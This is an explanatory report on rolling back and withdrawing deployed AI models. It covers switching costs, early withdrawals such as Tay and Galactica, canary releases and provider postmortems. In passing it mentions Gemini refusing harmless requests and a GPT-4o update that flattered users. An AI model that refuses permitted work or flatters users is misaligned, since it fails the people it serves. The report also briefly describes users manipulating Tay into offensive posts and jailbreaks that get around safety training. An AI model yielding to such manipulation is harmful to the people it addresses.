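# Rolling back and withdrawing deployed AI models, and what it costs

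## What it means to take back a deployed model

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it already use, for example to chat, write software or run part of a business. Taking it back means removing it, replacing it with an earlier version or limiting what it will do. Developers may do this because a fault comes to light after launch, because a government orders the removal or, far more often, because they need the old model's computing capacity for a newer one.

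Developers who release models in stages often defend the practice by saying they can undo a bad step. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described staged release as a way to gain time between stages to monitor misuse and study harms. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that real-world use helps a developer find problems its tests miss. The defence holds only while undoing a step remains practical. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expected users to become more dependent on deployed models as more people adopted them and used them for more sensitive tasks. If that is right, each generation of models will be harder to take back than the last, and a release that looked reversible at launch may not be reversible by the time a fault appears.

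### How a model reaches its users, and who holds the switch

A model consists of its weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most commercial models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests to those servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and keep them.

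The most familiar way to use a deployed model is through a chat application such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. The developer runs both the model and the interface and decides which version responds. Users may be able to choose among several models, but they cannot keep using one that the developer has removed. The developer can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

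Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), through which their own software sends requests to the model. The developer can still switch the model off, and Solaiman notes that it can also watch for risky behaviour and cap the number of requests. But the customer has built its software around one particular model, so the software's requests fail when that model is withdrawn.

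Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to models from several developers, and control over a model's retirement date depends on who operates the service. A model can therefore be withdrawn from one platform while it is still on sale on another. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's retirement dates cover the platforms it operates itself, which include versions of its service on all three clouds. Amazon and Google set their own dates for Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude. AWS's *Model lifecycle* tells Bedrock customers to go by Amazon's dates alone, except for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms, including the right to end service early over safety or compliance. Microsoft lets customers choose whether a deployment moves to each new default version, moves only when its current version expires, or does not upgrade automatically. A deployment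 with automatic upgrades turned off returns errors once its model retires.

No one can shut down every copy of a model whose weights have been downloaded. The developer can take down its own copy and stop offering the file, but every copy already downloaded keeps working. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a work on machine learning at scale, states that developers typically keep the most control over hosted models and the least over models released as parameters (weights).

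O'Brien and colleagues leave open-source models out of their framework because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" there. Use of these models still has a practical limit, since someone has to supply the computing infrastructure to run the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a model's release from people's ability to use it, and treats the scale of access as a factor in how well anyone can intervene on risks. A developer can't recall an open model of any size, but a very large one that few people can run is a smaller problem than a small one on a million laptops.

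### Snapshots and aliases

Customers who use a model through an API request it by name. Some names identify a snapshot, a version that does not change while the provider serves it and traditionally has a date in its name. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a different version at any time.

OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias "chat-latest", which follows the model that paying ChatGPT users get, was pointed to a new version on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. OpenAI advised businesses to build on other models. Google offers a similar "latest" alias and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version underneath. Aliases make a rollback easy because the provider can point the name back to the earlier version without customers having to edit their software. But they also let the provider change the model when customers haven't chosen to. A customer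 who pins a snapshot, meaning a fixed version, avoids these changes but has to organise the move to another model when the provider retires it.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that from the 4.6 generation on, an undated name refers to one fixed version. Even a fixed version can behave differently from one month to the next, because Anthropic may change the systems around the weights, including the safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that detect and block harmful requests. A developer can tighten a model's limits, or loosen them again, without changing the model itself.

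### The terms

A rollback returns a service to an earlier version of a model after a newer one has gone live. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update caused the model to flatter its users. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours.

In a withdrawal, the developer or an authority takes a deployed model or feature away from its users. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days because the model produced false statements. A suspension is a withdrawal meant to be temporary. For example, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026 after a US government order.

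Deprecation is a developer's announcement that a model's service will end, usually with a date. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5, which kept working, and set 30 November as its last day. Retirement is the planned end itself, normally because a newer model takes over. OpenAI (2026) set GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026 and left the API unchanged. On 14 October OpenAI gave three months' notice on its deprecations page that two GPT-4o snapshots would shut down in the API on 14 January 2027. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, and it gives no reason there for the shorter notice.

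A safety restriction limits what a deployed model will do without removing the model. Fable 5 returned from its suspension with such a restriction, a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique that prompted the government's order in over 99% of cases, but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. O'Brien and colleagues list other measures short of removal, including blocking particular users, capping the number of requests and forbidding high-stakes uses.

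Some steps don't fit any of these terms well. In September 2026, for example, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. It did this to save capacity and said the models were not deprecated.

The companies define their terms differently. "Legacy" is the most misleading, because Anthropic uses it for a model that gets no more updates and may be deprecated later, while Amazon Bedrock uses it for a model whose retirement is already scheduled.

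| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| End announced, model still works | Deprecated | Deprecated | Legacy |
| Model no longer answers ordinary requests | Shutdown | Retired | End-of-Life |
| Usual minimum notice | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model |

A rollback disrupts users much less than a withdrawal, because it returns them to a version they were using a week earlier, on which customers' programs have already run. A withdrawal may leave them with a weaker model or nothing at all. The quick rollback of GPT-4o is therefore poor evidence that a developer could remove GPT-4o altogether as easily. A rollback is also not always possible. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may have to pull earlier versions too if it cannot tell whether they share the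 fault.

Retirement is different because customers get warning and a recommended replacement. It isn't always final. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could offer them again. Some customers can also pay to keep using a retired model. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and a model's provider.

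### Who bears the cost

A model's reversal cost is the total cost, to everyone, of taking it back. Part of this is the switching cost, which is what users or organisations must spend, relearn or lose when they move from one model to another.

Individual users mostly lose something familiar. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, some subscribers told the company they needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. Anthropic advises people to keep a model's limited life in mind when relating to it, and notes that it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Researchers complain that they cannot repeat or extend a comparison with a model that no longer runs. Users lose less when a model is restricted for safety, but the model then refuses some reasonable requests.

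Taking back a model mainly creates engineering work for customer organisations, which have to test the replacement, rewrite instructions that suited the old model and repair whatever breaks. Sometimes the replacement rejects requests that used to work. For example, newer Claude models return an error if a program sets "temperature", a control on the randomness of the output, to anything but its default. Customers who fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own examples) lose more. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned version along with the model it was built on, and from 6 January 2027 its self-serve platform will accept no new fine-tuning jobs, so customers will not be able to repeat the training there on a successor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that suddenly shutting down a model that supports critical services could lead to deaths.

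The developer loses revenue while a model is off and may lose customers for good. A rival that leaves a similar model running can pick up the business. The developer may also face legal claims if its contracts did not reserve the right to pull the model. Even if nothing goes wrong, the developer or reseller bears an ongoing cost, because a quick return to an old model is possible only if someone keeps it ready to run. Microsoft keeps the previous major version of an OpenAI model available until its retirement date so that customers can switch back. Anthropic, however, says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones.

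A government department that uses a withdrawn model has the same migration work as any other customer and may lose a capability it relies on. A government that orders a withdrawal must also decide when the model may return, which requires people who can judge technical evidence. In the Fable 5 case, officials spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Anthropic and other companies, and researchers at the US Department of Commerce tested both the old and new safeguards.

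## Early withdrawals, 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2024, several developers withdrew AI systems within days or weeks of launch because they produced offensive or false output. The main cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, Meta's science model Galactica and a feature of Google's Gemini app that generated images of people. Each developer made the decision itself, under heavy public criticism, and the withdrawal did little harm to its business.

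### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, and Microsoft wanted the conversations for its research. Fortune (2016) noted on launch day that such chatbots were still research projects and might never become worth selling.

Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn from the people who talked to it, and some of them used this to make it post racist and misogynist tweets. Many of the worst came from users telling Tay to repeat a phrase. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) says that may be partly true, but it also gives a first-hand account of Tay making a crude reply about the singer Taylor Swift with little provocation. Microsoft took Tay offline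 about 16 hours after launch, by which time it had gained over 50,000 Twitter followers and posted over 96,000 tweets.

Microsoft could have tried a safety restriction instead of withdrawing Tay, such as adding to the canned answers the bot already gave on a few sensitive subjects. The company did delete some of the tweets, and users who believed staff were also rewriting Tay's replies protested under #JusticeForTay.

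Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could anticipate malicious use. Tay came back a week after the launch. NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* quotes Microsoft's explanation that it had "inadvertently activated" the chatbot during testing. Tay sent hundreds of accounts the same message, asking them to slow down, before Microsoft switched it off again. The company never relaunched Tay, and released a different chatbot, Zo, in December 2016.

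### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, said in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Kim and Chea, 2021) that about 2,000 people had used a pilot version for some six months before the launch, and that the company had drawn up a list of banned words from their conversations. A small pilot finds only the faults that its users happen to trigger, and the list turned out to be far too short when 820,000 people talked to the public version.

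The public version of Luda produced hate speech about lesbians, disabled people and pregnant women. Some users also had sexually explicit conversations with it and told others online how they had trained it to take part. Lee Hyo-jin's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (2021) reported that the chatbot drew more than 750,000 users in three weeks and that over 80% of them were teenagers. Pulse's *Korea’s controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) gave a much lower figure of 400,000 users. Scatter Lab at first defended the service and said that Luda only needed more training. As criticism grew, it announced a suspension on 11 January 2021 and promised to return with an improved version. The suspension is usually dated to 12 January, 20 days after launch.

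The training data was a second problem. Scatter Lab had trained Luda on private messages between couples, collected through Science of Love, an app that analysed people's chats for signs of affection. Users of the app said they had never agreed to this. South Korea's privacy regulator opened an investigation on 13 January, as Wooyoung Lee (2021) reported in *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe*. The company had announced the suspension two days earlier, although the headline suggests that the probe came first. In Italy's 2023 action against ChatGPT, by contrast, the regulator acted before the company did.

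On 15 January Scatter Lab decided to destroy Luda's database and the conversation model trained on it as soon as the official investigations ended, Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* (Iruda is another spelling of Luda). The company had called the withdrawal temporary, but destroying the model would leave it no old version to restore. In April the regulator fined it 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for eight violations of privacy law. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes this as the regulator's first penalty against an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information. By August 2021 Scatter Lab said it had erased the old data and was training a new Luda, with no date set for its return.

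### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta put online a demo of Galactica, a language model it had trained on 48 million scientific papers. Meta said the model could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Experts who tried the demo found that it produced biased and false statements, as Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reported.

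The team behind Galactica paused the demo on 17 November. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the team's statement that the models would stay available to researchers. Meta had therefore closed the demo website, but people outside the company still had the model.

Willison (2023) quotes a later account by Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's developers. Taylor's team had eight people and was far smaller than other teams building language models at the time. In the rush, it released a base model (one not trained further to behave as an assistant) without checking it. The team had assumed that people would take the demo in good faith despite its faults.

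Three months before it pulled the Galactica demo, Meta had defended BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that sometimes gave antisemitic answers, instead of withdrawing it, as Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*. Withdrawing either demo would have cost little, so the low cost can explain how Meta was able to pull Galactica quickly but not why it chose to.

### Gemini's images of people

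Google added image generation to its Gemini chat app at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures and complaining that the app often played down or left out white people. Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as a picture of a particular historical group. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

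Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday 22 February 2024 (date inferred from Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*) but left the rest of Gemini running. Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised extensive testing before the feature came back, and it stayed off for months.

| | Tay | Lee Luda | Galactica demo | Gemini's images of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
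| Fault | Racist and misogynist tweets | Hate speech; private messages used as training data | False and biased scientific text | Historically wrong pictures; refusals of harmless requests |
| Launch to withdrawal | About 16 hours | 20 days | Three days | About three weeks |
| Users | Over 50,000 Twitter followers | 400,000 to 820,000, depending on the source | No figure in Meta's statement | No figure in Google's account |
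| What depended on it | Microsoft's research | Some users' attachment to the chatbot | Meta's research on how people would use it | One feature of a chat app |
| Who decided | Microsoft | Scatter Lab | Meta's Galactica team | Google |
| Return | Briefly, by accident; Zo replaced it | New version in training by August 2021 | Models offered to researchers, without the demo | Off for months while Google worked on a better version |

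### Why taking them back was cheap

All of these systems were new, so the developers had no earlier version to restore. Each withdrawal returned users to where they had been before the launch, at most three weeks earlier. For example, Gemini users who lost the ability to generate images of people in February had not had it in January. There is also no sign that other companies had built products on these systems, so no customer's software stopped working when the developers switched them off.

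Withdrawing Tay and Galactica also cost their developers little income, because both were research projects meant mainly to show how people talk to such systems. According to Taylor, the Galactica team wanted to see what scientific questions people would ask, to help it train later models. Closing the demo ended that experiment, which had already lost much of its value because journalists were asking about subjects far outside the model's field.

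It also helped that the developers could remove the faulty part without changing anything else. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google Search and from the company's underlying models. Google could stop one kind of picture while people kept using Gemini for everything else, including other pictures.

Scatter Lab paid more than the other developers, though much of the expense had little to do with the withdrawal. It would have faced the fine for misusing people's messages and the lawsuit over the data even if Luda had stayed online. About 300 people joined the lawsuit at the start, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The loss of the model, however, was a reversal cost. Scatter Lab chose to destroy it to reassure users, and seven months later the company was still building a replacement.

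Tay was probably easier to remove because it had been online for only 16 hours, too short a time for many people to come to rely on it. Microsoft's other chatbot at the time, XiaoIce, was the same kind of product but had been available in China since 2014. Fortune put its audience on the social network Weibo at 15 million people. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a New York Times report that millions of young people exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day. They often turned to it after a broken heart or the loss of a job, and many told it that they loved it. If Microsoft had found Tay's fault in XiaoIce, it could have switched XiaoIce off just as fast, but many people would have lost something they relied on.

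### Where that explanation falls short

Kim Jong-youn of Scatter Lab said the company received many letters after it suspended its chatbot Lee Luda. One user wrote that Luda had sent birthday wishes when even the user's parents had not, and asked what to do without it. Kim was planning a relaunch, so he had good reason to stress how much people missed the chatbot, and he did not say how many had written. Many other users had come for different reasons. *RICoTA* (2025), a dataset of conversations that Korean users posted anonymously in an online community, centres on attempts to test Luda. Still, if even a few of the letters reflected how their writers felt, some people had become attached to Luda in less than three weeks and were worse off in late January than before Christmas.

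Research on AI companions gives reason to take such letters seriously. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companion apps during a regulatory change in China, argues that losing a companion differs from losing an online game or virtual world, where people may also lose routines and friends. Companion users mainly miss one particular partner, and some understand its removal as a death. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a comparison of disruptions across several platforms, describes a much milder case. When the companion app SpicyChat disappeared from iPhones, users complained about the inconvenience, but they could still reach the same companion on the web. Luda's users had no such alternative, and Scatter Lab's plan to rebuild the chatbot from new data would not necessarily have helped them. *When AI Companions Disappear* also finds that users may not accept a companion as the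 same one even when the service works.

These losses hardly affected Scatter Lab's decision, because the letters arrived after the suspension and the public criticism before it had all added to the pressure to switch Luda off. The company lost little by the reversal, but some of the losses fell on users who had no say in it. Two years later, users of Replika and Bing Chat objected in public when the developers restricted those chatbots, which made such losses much harder for a company to overlook.

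The Galactica withdrawal also drew objections from researchers who thought Meta had given in too easily. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, an open letter from the following week, discussed whether the model was dangerous at all. These objections concern whether the withdrawal was justified, and they are poor evidence that anyone depended on the demo. Few researchers can have come to rely on it in three days, and those who wanted the models could still get them from Meta. They lost a page where anyone could try Galactica without asking, and with it an easy way to study the model's faults in public.

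Google removed the ability to generate pictures of people from Gemini, one of its main products, and left it off for months. A gap that long should have been expensive if the feature had mattered much to users. Google could most likely tolerate the gap because the feature was only three weeks old, so few people had made it part of their work. A business that had used it every day for a year could not have waited and would have moved to another company's image generator. The gap also shows that a feature can take much longer to repair than to withdraw. Google could switch this one off in a day, but to bring it back, it had to retune the model to show a range of people where that made sense and follow the request where it did not.

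## How a hosted model is rolled back

A provider can roll back a hosted model by sending users' requests to the earlier version again. This works only if the provider notices a fault in the new version, has kept the earlier one and can find machines to run it on. Software engineers have long dealt with the same problems, and most of their methods carry over to models, though some work less well.

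Google traces most of its incidents to new software or changed settings in *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of one of its books on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017) advised engineers at other companies to plan the rollback before the release because they would eventually need it.

### Trying a new version on copied traffic

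Engineers can test a new version by sending it copies of real requests, called shadow traffic, while the old version keeps answering users. They discard the new version's answers or compare them with the old ones. Users never see the new version's mistakes. But a copied request to a chat model takes as much computing as a real one, so copying all of a service's traffic would roughly double the computing bill.

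Before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI did something similar with past conversations. It took recent ones between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write the last answer in each. It then used automated labelling to estimate how often the new answers would contain disallowed content. OpenAI cautioned that the results describe one point in time, since the traffic changes. The method also leaves out how users would have replied to the new answers, so it may miss a model that talks someone into a bad decision over twenty messages if each answer looks harmless on its own.

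Copied traffic is riskier with agents, models that act through tools such as email or a payment system. An agent that receives a copy of a request might send the same email twice. Google similarly warns that artificial traffic could cause a billing system to charge real customers. The provider has to replace the tools with simulated ones, which makes the test less realistic.

### Canary releases and staged rollouts

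In a canary release, the provider gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their results with everyone else's. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. Engineers who watch only the total could easily miss this, so they have to measure each version separately. This matters even more in ChatGPT, where live traffic already mixes models. OpenAI moves chats to a smaller model when a user reaches a limit, so a canary group that hit its limits more often would look worse even if the new version were just as good.

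A fault can also spread from one group to the other through a conversation. Google points out that an answer from the canary may change the user's next request, which the old version may then handle. Chat models are especially prone to this because each new answer depends on the earlier ones in the conversation. The provider can avoid the problem by keeping each conversation on one version throughout the test.

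If the canary goes well, a staged rollout extends the new version step by step. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes installing new software on a few machines in one data centre, then on all the machines there and finally worldwide, observing it after each step. The first stage can catch crashes and failed requests, but detecting subtler problems requires the larger groups that come later. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

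### How many conversations it takes to find a rare fault

Suppose a new version gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The chance that *n* conversations include at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 conversations. A test set of 5,000 conversations would have only a 39% chance of including one, even if it matched real use perfectly.

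A canary quickly exceeds 30,000 conversations. One that handles 500,000 conversations a day would produce about 50 dangerous answers on the first day. Nobody can read that many conversations, so the provider needs an automated detector. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it raises about 500 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 50 dangerous answers, only about one flag in eleven is correct.

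If staff can recognise the fault on sight, they could read all 550 flagged conversations, which would take about 18 hours at two minutes each. Otherwise the provider has to compare the 550 flags with those from an equally large group on the old version, where the detector would raise about 500. Both counts vary by chance, and the gap between them typically varies by about 32 (the square root of 500 + 550), so a gap of 50 after one day is weak evidence. After four days the expected gap is 200 and the typical variation is about 65, so chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the detector catches only half of the real cases, reaching the same confidence takes about two weeks.

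These figures hold only if someone knew what to look for and built a detector for it, and if the fault turns up evenly across conversations. A fault that affects a few users repeatedly, or appears only after days of use, takes longer to find.

### Feature flags and automatic rollback

A feature flag is a switch that turns one change on or off for chosen users without a new release. Google typically uses flags to release a change to between 1% and 10% of users, and expects engineers to be able to reverse each change separately. A model provider can put flags on the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message), the safety classifiers and how long the model reasons before answering. Flags work less well when a provider combines several changes. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant and removed its canvas feature in the same update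 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). If the new style had caused problems, engineers would also have had to decide whether to restore canvas.

A provider can't switch individual behaviours in a model's weights on or off, so if further training makes a model briefer but less accurate, it has to accept or reject both changes. For example, Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reported that OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

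OpenAI released the Luna update even though it gave more wrong answers, presumably because it thought the better style was worth the loss of accuracy. An ordinary program that changed in this way would count as broken, but faults in a model are often a matter of degree, and no test suite defines how the model should behave.

A rollback is hard to automate when the problem is in the model's answers. Google's tools monitor newly installed software for a set period and reverse the installation if the software crashes or otherwise malfunctions. A provider could do the same when a model's servers crash or respond too slowly. It could also roll back a model when refusals or flagged answers exceed a limit, but it would have to decide where to set that limit. Google warns that a strict limit raises so many false alarms that operators start to ignore or disable the check, while a loose one lets bad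 releases through.

Automation can also undo a rollback. On 25 July 2026, faulty settings caused errors in ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex, according to an incident report by OpenAI (2026). Engineers restored service in about 51 minutes by rolling the settings back. They also tried to block the faulty settings, but the block failed because of a bug. An automated deployment then reapplied the settings, causing a second disruption of about 34 minutes.

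### Keeping the old version ready to run

The fastest way to roll back a service is to keep two complete copies of it, one handling traffic and the other on standby. Engineers call this blue/green deployment. Rolling back only requires rerouting traffic, but the service needs twice the resources, which is expensive for a large model. Anthropic says its models are too big for single chips and that it spreads each one across tens of chips or more.

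A staged rollout makes a rollback easier because the old version keeps serving most users at first. If the provider rolls back when the new version has 5% of the traffic, the old version has to take back only that 5%. Once everyone has the new version, the provider will usually want the old one's machines for other work, and a rollback then means loading the old weights onto many machines again.

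Moving machines between models in a hurry can cause faults. On 10 February 2026, the servers running GPT-5.2 for paying ChatGPT users ran short of capacity for about 105 minutes because demand rose before they had fully recovered from an earlier reallocation (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers brought in capacity from other tiers, but some of it was incompatible and briefly caused problems for ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan. This was an ordinary shortage, but a full rollback would require the same kind of move on a larger scale. A provider can roll a model back in steps. When OpenAI reversed the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it completed the rollback for free users before paid subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

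If a team has not rolled back for a few weeks, Hilton recommends doing so for practice while nothing is wrong, then returning to the new version. The exercise may reveal that the two versions no longer work with the same data or that the automation has broken. For a model, it would also show how long the old version takes to load and whether there are enough machines for it.

Rolling back to an old version also restores its weaknesses. In *Design for Recovery*, a chapter on secure systems, Joyner, McCune and colleagues reject both always allowing rollback and never allowing it. Engineers who can always roll back may reopen a security hole that attackers already know how to use, but without rollback they can't return to a stable version when an update fails. One compromise is to keep a list of versions that engineers must not restore.

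The same conflict arises when a developer has trained a new version to resist a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Rolling back would make the jailbreak work again, possibly after details of it had spread. Safeguards outside the weights can reduce this risk because they can stay in place when the weights change. For example, the two October versions of Luna use the same safeguards, so OpenAI could return to the earlier one without removing them, though the more flattering answers would also return.

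### Rolling back or shipping a fix

When users can see a fault, Hilton advises against leaving the new version running while engineers write a quick repair. People who write code under pressure make mistakes, and he had seen hurried repairs at Google fail or make the problem worse. Google's teams therefore roll back first and investigate afterwards, and they do not treat a request for a rollback as an attack on the people who made the release.

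The case for rolling back first is even stronger when the fault lies in the model's weights, because a proper repair requires more training and another round of tests. The provider can change the system prompt or add a classifier much sooner, but that change may also have side effects. Fixing the current version makes more sense when the old version has a serious weakness of its own, or when the provider understands the fault and can correct it without affecting anything else.

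### Anthropic's postmortems of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two postmortems (engineering reports on what went wrong) about periods when Claude gave worse answers. The problems came from the software that runs the models and from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, not from the model weights. The reports are still useful evidence about rolling back a model, because faulty weights can also make answers somewhat worse for some people.

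Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers bugs from August and September 2025. The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. When it began on 5 August, it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the bug far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. Users sent to the wrong server tended to be sent there again, so some got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

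The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third had been hidden by a workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper bug.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its existing benchmarks, spot checks and canary releases missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not reported them. A provider with such rules can't simply have its staff read every conversation that a detector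 flags.

The second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers three changes in March and April 2026. On 4 March the company reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In the company's own tests, less reasoning had slightly lowered intelligence but made answers much faster. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A check for errors would not have caught the problem, because nothing had malfunctioned.

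On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the program clear it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug. A canary lasting less than an hour would probably have missed it too, since it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for longer than that.

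The last change, on 16 April, added word limits to the system prompt. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company removed the limits on 20 April. It kept Claude Opus 4.7, which it had also launched on 16 April, in service.

| Fault | Introduced | Undone | Time | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
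| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 days | Fix |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days | Rollback |
| Likely words dropped | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | About 10 days; over two weeks | Rollback and a fix |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | Rollback |
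| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Fix |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | Rollback |

Most of this time went on finding the faults and deciding they were real. Anthropic announced in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), at 18:30 on 12 September that one of the bugs also affected Opus 3, and ten minutes later that it had acted on every known cause. OpenAI needed less than an hour to find and reverse its faulty settings in July 2026, because a failed login is an obvious error. Anthropic's routing bug is an exception, since the fix took until 18 September to reach every platform.

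User complaints are an unreliable way to find subtle faults. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study of over 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Even for pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because people had come to expect more. A provider that rolled back whenever complaints rose would sometimes reverse a harmless update. But users can also be right when the provider's tests are wrong. Willison (2026) noted in a post about the Claude Code update that two months of complaints had turned out to be about real problems.

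After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. These did not prevent the 2026 faults, which arose in Claude Code and did not affect the API. The company has since promised gradual rollouts, broader tests and a waiting period for any change that might make Claude less capable. It will still have to decide how large a decline justifies a rollback, a threshold each company has had to set for itself. Anthropic removed its word limits because of a 3% drop on one test, while OpenAI released the Luna update despite lower scores on several. The tests measure different things, so the results aren't directly comparable.

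### What a rollback leaves in place

Ordinary software can leave behind data that an older version cannot read. Hilton gives the example of a release that changes a database's layout. If engineers then roll back the program, they run the old version on a layout that nobody has tested it with. He recommends first releasing an intermediate version that adds no features but can handle the new layout, so that engineers always have a safe version to return to.

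Saved conversations cause a different problem because the old model can read them. If a faulty version has praised a user's bad business plan for a week, the restored version reads that praise before it answers and may keep praising the plan. Conversations routinely outlast the model that wrote them. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) recorded that when OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June 2026, existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model. After a rollback, a user can avoid the faulty version's influence by starting a new conversation, but loses the useful parts of the old one.

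Stored memories, the notes that a chat application keeps about a user, can also carry the fault into new conversations. A faulty version might have wrongly noted that the user is an expert investor, and later versions would treat this as a fact. The provider could delete every note written since the update, but would lose the accurate ones too. To be more selective, it needs a record of which version wrote each note and a way to tell which notes are wrong.

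An agent's actions are harder to reverse because they change things outside the provider's systems. A customer may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup or cancel an order, but can't take back an email that someone has read. The provider often has no access to the systems where the agent worked, so customers need their own logs of what the agent did and which version was running. Without them, they won't know where to look after a rollback.

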